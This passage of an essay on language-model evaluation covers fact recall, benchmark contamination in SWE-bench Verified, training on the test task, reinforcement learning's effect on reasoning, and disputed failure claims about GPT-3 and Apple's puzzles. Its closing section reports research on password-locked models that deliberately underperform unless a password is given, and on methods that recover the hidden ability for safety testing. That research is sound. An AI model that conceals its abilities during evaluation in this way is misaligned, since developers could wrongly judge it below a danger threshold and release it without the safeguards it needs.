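He and colleagues treat the probe's result as a close measure of what the model knows. But the comparison is uneven in the way Firestone warned about. The probe was trained on many labelled sentences that showed which distinction the researchers cared about, while the model had to infer it from one instruction without examples. Some of the gap between 97% and 56.1% is therefore due to this difference in preparation.

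The comparison between base and chat models avoids much of this problem, since the same methods apply to both. Post-training hardly changed the probe's scores but considerably improved answers to direct questions about grammar. It seems to have made existing knowledge easier to bring out without adding much. Answers to questions about meaning, such as whether a helmet or a cap can absorb shocks, did not improve in the same way.

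### Missing and unreachable facts in recent models

The models in these experiments are small or old, and researchers cannot open the weights of most leading models to look for a fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, therefore tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, through their answers alone. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, for example that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and used two criteria:

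- A fact is *encoded* if the model can supply it after reading the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, usually about 100 words. The model has to succeed in more than half of its attempts on at least one of two such tasks, without reasoning first.
- A fact is *known* if the model gets more than half of its attempts right on each of four ordinary questions. Two ask where Oasis first played and two ask who first played at the Boardwalk.

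The strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning, and 11–12% with it. Most of their wrong answers on this test therefore concern facts that they can complete in the original context. Small models often lacked the facts altogether. The smallest version of Google's open model Gemma 3, with one billion parameters, had not encoded 85% of them, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion.

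Gemini 3 Pro had encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but it recalled them less reliably. It had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. This is roughly what one would expect from Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, if obscure facts appear in fewer different texts.

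However, the two criteria are not equally strict, and this alone can produce a gap. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks, independently of the others. It will pass at least one of the two encoding tasks 99% of the time but all four questions only 66% of the time, even though all six tasks are equally hard. Real results are not independent, so the effect is smaller. It also cannot explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded even on direct questions alone.

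The encoding test may also overestimate what a model has stored. A hundred words about a band's early years narrow down the possible clubs, so a strong model may sometimes guess the answer without having stored it. Calderon and colleagues selected facts that should be hard to guess. A further check would be to test a model on Wikipedia passages written after its training ended. If it completed many of those correctly, it would be inferring the answers from the context.

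Reasoning before answering helped the reasoning models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model find facts it already has, since questions like these need no long chain of deductions.

#### Recognising a reversed answer

Calderon and colleagues also found a milder reversal curse in recent models. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 74% of the encoded facts in reverse, 9 points less than in the direct order. Reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder than direct ones. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in reverse.

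The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. When "Oasis" is among the options, the model no longer has to recall Oasis from the Boardwalk. It can check where each listed band first played, which is the direction it learned. Reasoning may help in the same way, since a model can name several bands from Manchester and check each of them. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2. The results are therefore compatible with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding of two separate entries, one of which may be missing.

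#### Small hints and strict scoring

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that giving a model only the first token of the right answer corrects a large share of its errors, across 16 models and seven languages. The more the token gives away, the weaker the evidence that the model had already stored the answer. For example, if the question is about the capital of Australia and the hint is "Can", a model that knows the names of Australian cities could complete it without knowing which one is the capital.

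Other errors come mostly from the form of the answer rather than from storage or recall. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 trivia questions that a base model answered correctly and a further trained version of it got wrong. In 77.3% of these cases, the new answer failed only because it was too wordy or in the wrong format for a scorer that required an exact match, not because the further training had erased the fact. A prompt with four solved examples recovered 90% of the answers.

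### Why neither simple view fits

A model can answer a question wrongly even when training supplied the fact. The biographies show this directly, because the researchers knew that every fact was in the training texts, and the model could complete those texts almost perfectly. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that this is common in practice, at least for facts from Wikipedia and the strongest models.

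In a sense, a better prompt would have succeeded on the biographies, as the parable of the two tests suggests. Given the first four sentences about Anya Briar Forger, the model would probably name her employer, even though those sentences don't mention it. But a tester could write that prompt only by already knowing her birth date, birth city, university and field of study, and their order. Thousands of questions with answers about other people did not get the model to answer an ordinary question, and rewording the requests for the reversed names did not help either.

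These failures are due to the weights, even though the weights contain the fact, because training determines both which facts a model stores and which prompts can retrieve each one. Rewriting the biographies added no facts and did not change the questions, so the whole gain came from training that made stored facts more accessible.

Before blaming a failure on missing knowledge, a tester therefore has to rule out the other explanations. If GPT-5 cannot say who played their first gig at the Boardwalk, the tester can read the full reply in case the scorer missed a right answer, let the model reason, ask where Oasis first played, and supply the paragraph that leads up to the fact. If the model names the club when asked about Oasis, the fact is stored in that direction. If every attempt fails, the fact is probably either not in the weights or stored in a form that no ordinary user could reach.

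## Experiments that change the training and keep the test

Allen-Zhu and Li raised a small model's score from 9.7% to 96.6% by rewriting its training texts while keeping the facts and the questions the same. Outsiders cannot do this with a leading chatbot, because retraining one costs too much and its training texts are secret. Researchers instead give the same test to existing models with different training, or train an existing model a little further and test it again. If the configuration stays the same, a lasting change in the score comes from the weights. But the model may have learned a skill, the answers to this test, or only the test's format, and the score doesn't show which.

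### Right answers that make unlikely text

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy and colleagues, argues that a model trained to predict likely text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on a task that anyone could work out mechanically. Perfect scores would hide this effect, so McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which models still make mistakes, including simple ciphers. In rot-13, for example, each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet, so "stay" becomes "fgnl".

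Decoding a shift cipher takes the same steps whatever the message is. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the original sentence was likely and only 13% when it was unlikely. It also did far better with rot-13, which people use online to hide spoilers, than with a shift of two places, which is no harder but much rarer.

Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the model decodes imperfectly, so that the letters favour the correct but unusual sentence by only 10 to 1, while its training on ordinary text favours a familiar sentence by 50 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives 5 to 1 in favour of the familiar sentence. With perfect decoding, the letters would rule out the familiar sentence, however common it was.

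A model that makes such errors is not necessarily playing a poor student, because nothing in the prompt calls for one. However, the evidence about training is indirect, because McCoy and colleagues inferred its influence from the questions GPT-4 got wrong rather than by retraining the model.

Step-by-step reasoning should reduce a model's bias toward familiar text, because it makes the model more reliable at decoding ciphers. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, particularly on rare versions of common tasks. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, and it used more tokens on the unlikely ones. The strongest models of 2026 may make too few mistakes on such short ciphers for the effect to show.

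### Models that had seen the solutions

Training can also raise a score without much improving the skill the test is meant to measure. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code, and its changes must pass tests it cannot see. The projects and the original solutions are public, so the solutions can end up in a model's training data.

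*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem text did not ask for. The model's written reasoning nevertheless mentioned the parameter and placed its introduction around version 4.1 of the software.

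OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem. GPT-5 had the original repair and could change its approach over 15 turns. Because it could easily give the repair away, a second model checked how much GPT-5 had revealed in the clearest cases. GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair from a fragment of the problem description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem and its repair from the problem's identifier alone.

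So all three models had seen at least some of the material. Reciting a repair when questioned doesn't prove that a model used it during the test, though the `edit_only` case comes close to proving it. OpenAI also found that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but gives no estimate of how many points this adds to a score.

The same audit found an error in the opposite direction. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The tests or the description had serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description left out.

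That makes 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the test. If no ordinary repair could pass them, a perfect programmer with no inside information would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Near that limit, a model gains increasingly from remembering what the hidden tests require, so a small lead over a rival is weak evidence of better programming.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI at first recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. When it questioned models on that benchmark, it had found fewer and milder cases, and no model had reproduced a complete repair. According to *The Automated Understudy*, published in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 because roughly 30% of SWE-bench Pro's problems were also faulty.

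### Training on the test task

A developer can prepare a model for a test without showing it any of the test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call any use of knowledge about a test during training "training on the test task". Some developers add questions and answers to a base model's training text, and others choose the mixture of texts that leads to the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a systematic way to choose the texts. A small classifier estimates how closely each document resembles benchmark questions, and the developer keeps only the top tenth of the text.

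Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this cheating, but it makes comparisons between models hard to interpret. They tested 56 base models and split them at November 2023, about when developers began to report such practices. To compare old and new models that had used the same amount of computation in training, they fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN.

Here r is the score from blind guessing, C is the training computation, and c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computation. That advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

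The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose advantage fell to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from chance.

A higher score on MMLU could reflect more knowledge or more skill at choosing a letter. To separate the two, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used both methods that Biderman and colleagues compared: choosing a letter and comparing full answers. In HellaSwag, the third test in the table, the correct answer is the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

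| Test | Gap between newer and older models, choosing a letter | Gap, comparing full answers | Gap, choosing a letter after the same practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC Challenge | 12.0 points | 0.1 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 11.4 points | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |

The newer models led only when they had to choose a letter, so most of their lead on these tests came from the format. Memorised test questions probably don't explain the lead, because they should have helped with full answers too. Training on the practice questions for MMLU also removed the gaps on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which suggests that the models needed familiarity with this kind of question more than with its subject.

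The researchers also produced the gap deliberately by training copies of the older models on the practice material and comparing them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the real newer models had. When the researchers trained both groups further on the practice material, the gaps shrank to 0.6 points.

Practice also changes which models seem to have an ability. Older models trained with little computation score near the level of guessing on MMLU, and scores begin to rise only at about the scale of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Because of such jumps, people have said that some abilities emerge suddenly in large models. After the models trained on 64,000 practice questions, the rise began at about the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. Much smaller models therefore had knowledge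 that their earlier scores did not reflect, because they could not yet use the answer format.

### The same practice for every model

The remedy is to let every model practise before the test. Zhang joined two of the researchers to try this on a larger scale, and Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, describe the procedure for 61 open models and 24 benchmarks:

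1. Take the training questions that come with a benchmark, at least 1,000 and at most 50,000 of them.
2. Train each model on these questions for five passes, and repeat this with three different learning rates, which control how much each step changes the weights.
3. Keep the version that does best on a separate set of validation questions.
4. Score that version on the test questions and rank the models.

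Zhang and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well the rankings from two benchmarks agree. τ is 1 if both benchmarks put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ) ÷ 2. The average τ was 0.52 when they tested the models as released and 0.76 after practice. On average, two benchmarks therefore ordered roughly 24% of pairs differently at first and 12% afterwards.

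Practice improved the agreement between model rankings for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics tests, agreement rose from a moderate 0.55 to 0.84. The ranking after practice is therefore a better guide for choosing a model to train further, because it is more likely to hold on a new task.

#### What the practice adds

Consistent rankings could still be misleading, because a model trained on 50,000 questions may learn the subject as well as the format. The final ranking may then show how fast each model learns instead of what it knew before that training.

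Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this with a measurement that involves no practice, a kind of test that "Simulators" allowed as an exception. They measured how well each model predicted Wikipedia articles, research papers and forum posts from 2025, which none of the models could have read. Among base models, the ranking by prediction before practice agreed well with the benchmark rankings after practice, with an average τ of 0.78, so the practice did not create that order. For assistants the agreement was only 0.51, probably because post-training makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text while improving its test scores.

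This check compares how the models rank, but it doesn't show how much each of them learned from the added training. That training was substantial: Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used 600,000 mathematics problems, containing about 200 million tokens. An older model that matches a newer one's GSM8K score afterward may already have been able to reason that well, or it may have learned to during the training. The multiple-choice results are easier to interpret, because the newer models had no lead when the format was different.

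The choice of practice material also affects the score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. A tester who picks one collection for all models may therefore favour some of them without knowing it.

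Practice also isn't always possible. Many recent benchmarks have no training questions, and some companies do not let customers retrain their models. A customer who will use a model as it comes should look at the ordinary score anyway. Zhang and colleagues want to report a model's potential alongside its performance, not in place of it.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

The hardest case is the training that turns a base model into a reasoning model. Reinforcement learning can reward a solution only if the model writes it, so perhaps the training just selects among solutions the base model could already produce.

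#### Base models with many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when k was large. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

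An invented test, half of it easier problems and half harder ones, shows how the order can reverse.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt on an easier problem | 60% | 95% |
| Chance per attempt on a harder problem | 2% | 0% |
| Score with one attempt | 31% | 47.5% |
| Score with 128 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Training made this model much more dependable on the easier problems, but it stopped trying the approach that occasionally worked on the harder ones.

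Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved at least once. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a base model and its trained version both solved 63.3%. The base model alone solved another 13.3%, and the trained model solved none that the base model missed. On MATH-500, the base model alone solved 3.6% and the trained model alone 1.0%. The base models also gave high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit for this kind of training. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, could go beyond that limit.

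#### A gain without any training

If reinforcement learning mostly selects among answers the base model can already produce, a better way of sampling from that model should give a similar gain. Aayush Karan and Yilun Du tested this idea in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). Their method raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to a power, such as the fourth, to favour answers that were already likely.

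This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution one token at a time. In the earlier sampling example, the right answer had a probability of 40%, and two wrong answers with the same first token had 30% each. At a temperature of 0.25, the probability of the right answer falls to about 16%, because the first step compares only first tokens, and the one shared by the wrong answers has a probability of 60%. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power gives 0.4⁴ for the right answer against 2 × 0.3⁴ for the wrong ones, so the right answer rises to 61%.

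No software can list all possible answers, so the method approximates doing so. It picks a point in a finished answer, has the model rewrite everything after it, and usually keeps the new version if the model assigns it a higher probability. This takes several times as much computation as generating an ordinary answer, but requires no training or answer key. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics base model. The trained version of this model received its additional training on mathematics problems only.

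| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, lowering the temperature alone produced about two thirds of the gain from training. Anyone who compares a base model at temperature 1 with its trained version will therefore credit the training with points that lowering the temperature could have produced. But equal scores don't prove that the two methods solve the same problems, or that longer training would stop raising the score at the same level.

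#### When a right answer is a lucky guess

Lucky guesses weaken the comparison at large k, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random has a 12% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and about a 64% chance in 1,024 attempts (1 − 0.999^1024). A real model can do better without solving the problem, since it can rule out many numbers.

Guessing also helps the base model more than the trained one. Reinforcement learning makes answers less varied, so a trained model that is wrong may give the same wrong number hundreds of times, while a base model gives hundreds of different ones. Part of the base model's lead at large k may be due to this variety.

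Yue and colleagues knew of the problem, so they read the solutions to the hardest questions themselves and found at least one sound solution for most of these questions. Their programming results are also harder to explain by luck, because few random programs pass the tests.

Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) extended the objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. Under this rule, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent AIME problems even with 1,024 attempts. Another language model judged the reasoning, and it may have scored the trained model's solutions higher because trained models write tidier ones. Still, the result shows that the base model's advantage can depend on the scoring rule.

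#### Longer training and combined skills

Other critics think the training in these comparisons was too short or too narrow. *ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, continued reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps, on logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and programming. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, the opposite of what one would expect if training only improved what the model could already do well.

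Even so, a model that fails every attempt may still be able to solve the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average will fail 1,024 times in a row about 90% of the time. The starting model had also been trained on a stronger model's solutions, so it was not a pure base model.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, offers a cleaner experiment. They invented operations on strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so the model could not have seen them before. The model first learned each operation separately. It then received rewards for solving problems that combined two operations, and afterwards it could also solve problems that combined more than two. Neither rewards for single operations nor training on written solutions to the two-step problems had this effect. The model had evidently learned how to combine operations,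 a skill it had not gained from learning them separately.

The line between selecting and adding is less sharp when a problem takes many steps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. By the two thresholds in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, the problem has gone from practically impossible to solvable some of the time, although the base model could already do every step. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the definition.

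#### The dispute in 2026

Wang and Heckel applied the idea of equal practice to this dispute. Their practice needs only one question with a known answer, which teaches the model the format. The model then trains on the test questions without their answers and is rewarded for giving its own most frequent answer to each.

Such a reward can make a model more consistent, but it adds no information about the right answers. If the right answer appears in 40% of the samples and no other reaches 20%, training pushes the model towards it, but training would also push the model towards a wrong answer that appeared in 50%.

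Various teams trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, and in the published scores their versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After all the models received the same additional training, the lead almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the teams' versions. Some Llama models showed a similar pattern. To check that the models had not just adapted to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on one half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The results were almost the same.

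They conclude that much of the reported gain was familiarity with the task, which is plausible for these models. But the practice they gave the base model was itself reinforcement learning, so it was no longer a base model in the final comparison. The experiment shows that resource-intensive training recipes achieved little that a less intensive one could not, but it doesn't show what the less intensive one added. The original 27-point lead also came from comparing results in different teams' papers, so part of it may be due to their test settings.

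The Qwen models may be unusual as well. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from training with random rewards and 29.1 points from training with rewards for correct answers. Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so this model must have had much of the ability already. Other model families gained far less from random rewards, so a result for Qwen alone is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

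One group of models in Wang and Heckel's comparison, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, kept its lead. These models had learned from the solutions of a much stronger model, and their result agrees with what Yue and colleagues found about distillation. The effect of reinforcement learning is less settled. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model if the problems follow a suitable order.

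For short training on ordinary mathematics problems, the evidence favours the view that training selects among abilities the model already has, since better sampling or a reward that doesn't use the correct answers achieves nearly as much. Yuan and colleagues' experiments with invented operations are good evidence that training on the right problems can also teach a model something new. Nearly all of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on the strongest reasoning models because the companies behind them do not release the base versions.

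## Claims that a model cannot do something

Outsiders have publicly disputed two well-known claims that a model cannot do something. In both cases they changed the test and got successes that the original testers had missed, but part of the failure remained.

### Marcus and Davis on GPT-3

In August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a harsh assessment of GPT-3, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, in MIT Technology Review. It included six short texts that GPT-3 had continued absurdly. In one, somebody pours a glass of cranberry juice, absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice, cannot smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." The article concluded that the model learns correlations between words and nothing about the world.

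OpenAI had not given two critics, Marcus and Davis, access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* gives the complete log of their 157 tests, which they counted as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7 with some further adjustments, and the verdict often changed between the two runs.

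| Prompt | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A table is wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half (failure) | Take the table apart (success) |
| Someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette | The butt gets stuck in the glass (success) | The text drifts to a cremation association (failure) |
| At your birth, your mother was in Barcelona and your father in Tokyo | Born in Barcelona (success) | Born in Tokyo (failure) |
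| Grape juice in cranberry juice | Death (failure) | A brother looks alarmed (failure) |

The article used the table, cigarette and grape juice examples. For the first two, it printed the failed run and linked to the full log. Someone who read only the article would not learn that the same weights had produced sensible output from the same text at another setting.

The totals are an even weaker measure of GPT-3, and Marcus and Davis themselves warned that the numbers were "essentially meaningless". They wrote the prompts to be difficult, tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that the game answered reasonably, without recording how many. If they had started with 1,000 prompts and dropped 900, and GPT-3 could handle those 900 and half of the rest, it would have scored 95% on the full set but only 50% in the published log.

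The game was also a poor substitute for testing the model directly. Gwern Branwen explains in *GPT-3* that the game's developers had trained the model further on text adventures, added hidden text to the prompts and altered the sampling. The first reply to a custom prompt came from the older GPT-2, to discourage people from using the game as a back door to GPT-3. When Summers-Stay gave GPT-3 itself the prompts that had failed in the game, about half succeeded.

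Gwern set a strict standard for critics to meet before blaming a failure on the model, and OpenAI's own evaluation of GPT-3 would not have met it. In OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 did worse than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but other people's prompts later raised its score above 70%.

#### The grape juice

Marcus and Davis expected the objection about prompts and answered it in the article. They reported a longer prompt that works, in which they state that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, repeat the story, and offer two options. GPT-3 chose "This is a safe mixture."

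One success between two options is weak evidence, since guessing would succeed half the time. A better test, of the kind Harding and Sharadin propose, would replace the grape juice with bleach and see whether the answer changed. The article reports no such check, but the log contains something close to it for the original wording. When the glass held bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, GPT-3 at temperature 0 wrote an ending in which the drinker went to hospital, and Marcus and Davis marked all three as successes. When it held grape juice, the drinker died. The ending was bad in all four cases, so the three successes are hardly better evidence of knowledge about poisons than the failure is of ignorance.

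Critics and defenders explain the continuation in nearly the same way. According to MIT Technology Review, death tends to follow a phrase such as "You are very thirsty. So you drink it." Gwern points out that writers rarely include irrelevant details, so including them in a prompt implies that they matter. If a story mentions that the drinker cannot smell anything, the drinker is usually about to be poisoned. By that standard, the continuation was a good prediction even though it was a bad answer, and the prompt did not specify which was required.

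GPT-3 also lost marks in some cases for keeping to the story. In one prompt, a diner tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour for a spoon, which is marked as a failure in the log on the grounds that nobody does that in a restaurant.

Marcus and Davis replied that the user has "no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work, and this argument is stronger than any of their examples. Better prompts do not refute it, because it is a claim about reliability. Someone who wants to know whether two drinks are safe together needs the right answer from the wording that comes to mind. The log supports this claim well, since so many answers changed with the sampling settings. It gives much less support to the claim that GPT-3 had no knowledge of the things it wrote about.

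#### Later models on the same prompts

The forum post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reports that GPT-3 correctly answered all of Marcus's questions that GPT-2 had failed, as Gwern had found before. *GPT-3*, an archive of posts from the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives GPT-3 a lower score of five to seven out of nine, depending on how strict the marking is. It also explains why the improvement did not end the argument. If GPT-2 can answer 20% of all reasoning questions and GPT-3 can answer 40%, a critic can still find plenty of new failures. Even a model that answers 98% of questions correctly fails 20 of every 1,000, which is enough material for several articles.

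In June 2022, Davis and Marcus repeated their tests on text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) reports fewer bizarre answers and strange tangents, and subtler mistakes. The answers also varied much less from run to run, although the temperature was still 0.7.

These reruns used different weights, so they cannot show what the 2020 model could have done with better prompts. They also cannot show how much the general skill improved, because the failures had been public for two years and a developer could have trained on them. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) raised that suspicion in its title, after a question that had once produced nonsense got the same sensible answer every time. New questions of the same kind would have tested the general skill better.

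### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple evaluated reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. The model had to write out every move, and a program checked the list.

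The models solved small puzzles, and writing out reasoning helped with medium ones. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models tested, this happened between seven and ten disks. Near that size, the models also began to reason less, although they had room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Marcus wrote about the result under the headline "A knockout blow for LLMs?"

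The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. Its first objection was that the list of moves grows so fast that it eventually exceeds the number of tokens a model may write, and models sometimes write that they are cutting the list short for this reason. Its second was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the scorer counted these cases as failures.

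Lawsen then asked the models for a short program that would print the moves instead of the moves themselves. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this well for the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves to solve. The trial was small, and Lawsen later said that the paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

The second objection is right. Whether the first is right depends on the size of the puzzle, as a rough calculation shows. The calculation assumes that each move takes ten tokens and that the model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others.

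| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

Claude could write up to 64,000 tokens. That is too few to list the moves for 15 disks, regardless of the model's ability, but ample for eight or ten, even if the model writes the list in both its reasoning and its answer. The token limit therefore explains the failures on the largest puzzles, but not where the collapse began. The last column suggests that occasional slips could explain the rest. A model that almost never gets a single move wrong will still fail on long lists, because one wrong move spoils the whole answer.

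The program doesn't settle the matter either. The recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi appears in many programming textbooks, so a model can write it from memory. Writing it shows that the model has the method, but not that it can carry out the method for a thousand steps without a computer, which is closer to what the original test measured.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiment with both objections in mind. They had models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that no single answer was too long, and the models still began to fail at around eight disks. On river crossings that have a solution, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because puzzles that large are solvable only with a boat that holds at least four people, and then two pairs can cross and one can bring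 the boat back, repeatedly. The Apple researchers had also reported that Claude failed with only three pairs, a solvable puzzle of 11 moves, while it managed 31 moves on the Tower of Hanoi. They suspected that the web contains few worked examples of the river crossing, which would make training the cause of this failure.

Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues eliminated the failure on the disk puzzle by using a different harness. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports that small models such as GPT-4.1-mini solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model the current position and the strategy and asked for one move. The software sampled several answers for each move and accepted one only when it led the others by enough votes. The model had to apply a stated rule correctly most of the time, while the software tracked the position and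 filtered out errors.

So the collapse was real for a model working alone in one long answer, but it is weak evidence about whether the same model could solve the puzzle with help. All these results come from models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may well go longer before their first mistake.

### Tests where a wrong "cannot" is costly

Underestimating a model can be dangerous when a developer is testing whether it could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Developers commonly set a threshold for such abilities and add stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. A developer who wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold may release it without the protection it needs, while the opposite mistake wastes time and money.

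Elicitation is the search for a configuration that brings out the best a model can do. To find out how strongly a failed search indicates that a model lacks an ability, some researchers have built models known to conceal one and checked which methods recover it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models that performed well on tasks such as programming and mathematics when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise answered like a much weaker model. The experimenters then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. Further training on a handful of good solutions was often enough to restore it fully. Training on one kind of task could also restore performance on others.

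When the testers had no good solutions to train the model on, they could still reward it for correct answers. This often worked too, but less dependably, because a locked model may hardly ever produce a correct answer to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that training is therefore least reliable for abilities beyond those of the people who would have to write the examples, which are also the abilities a tester would most like to be sure about.

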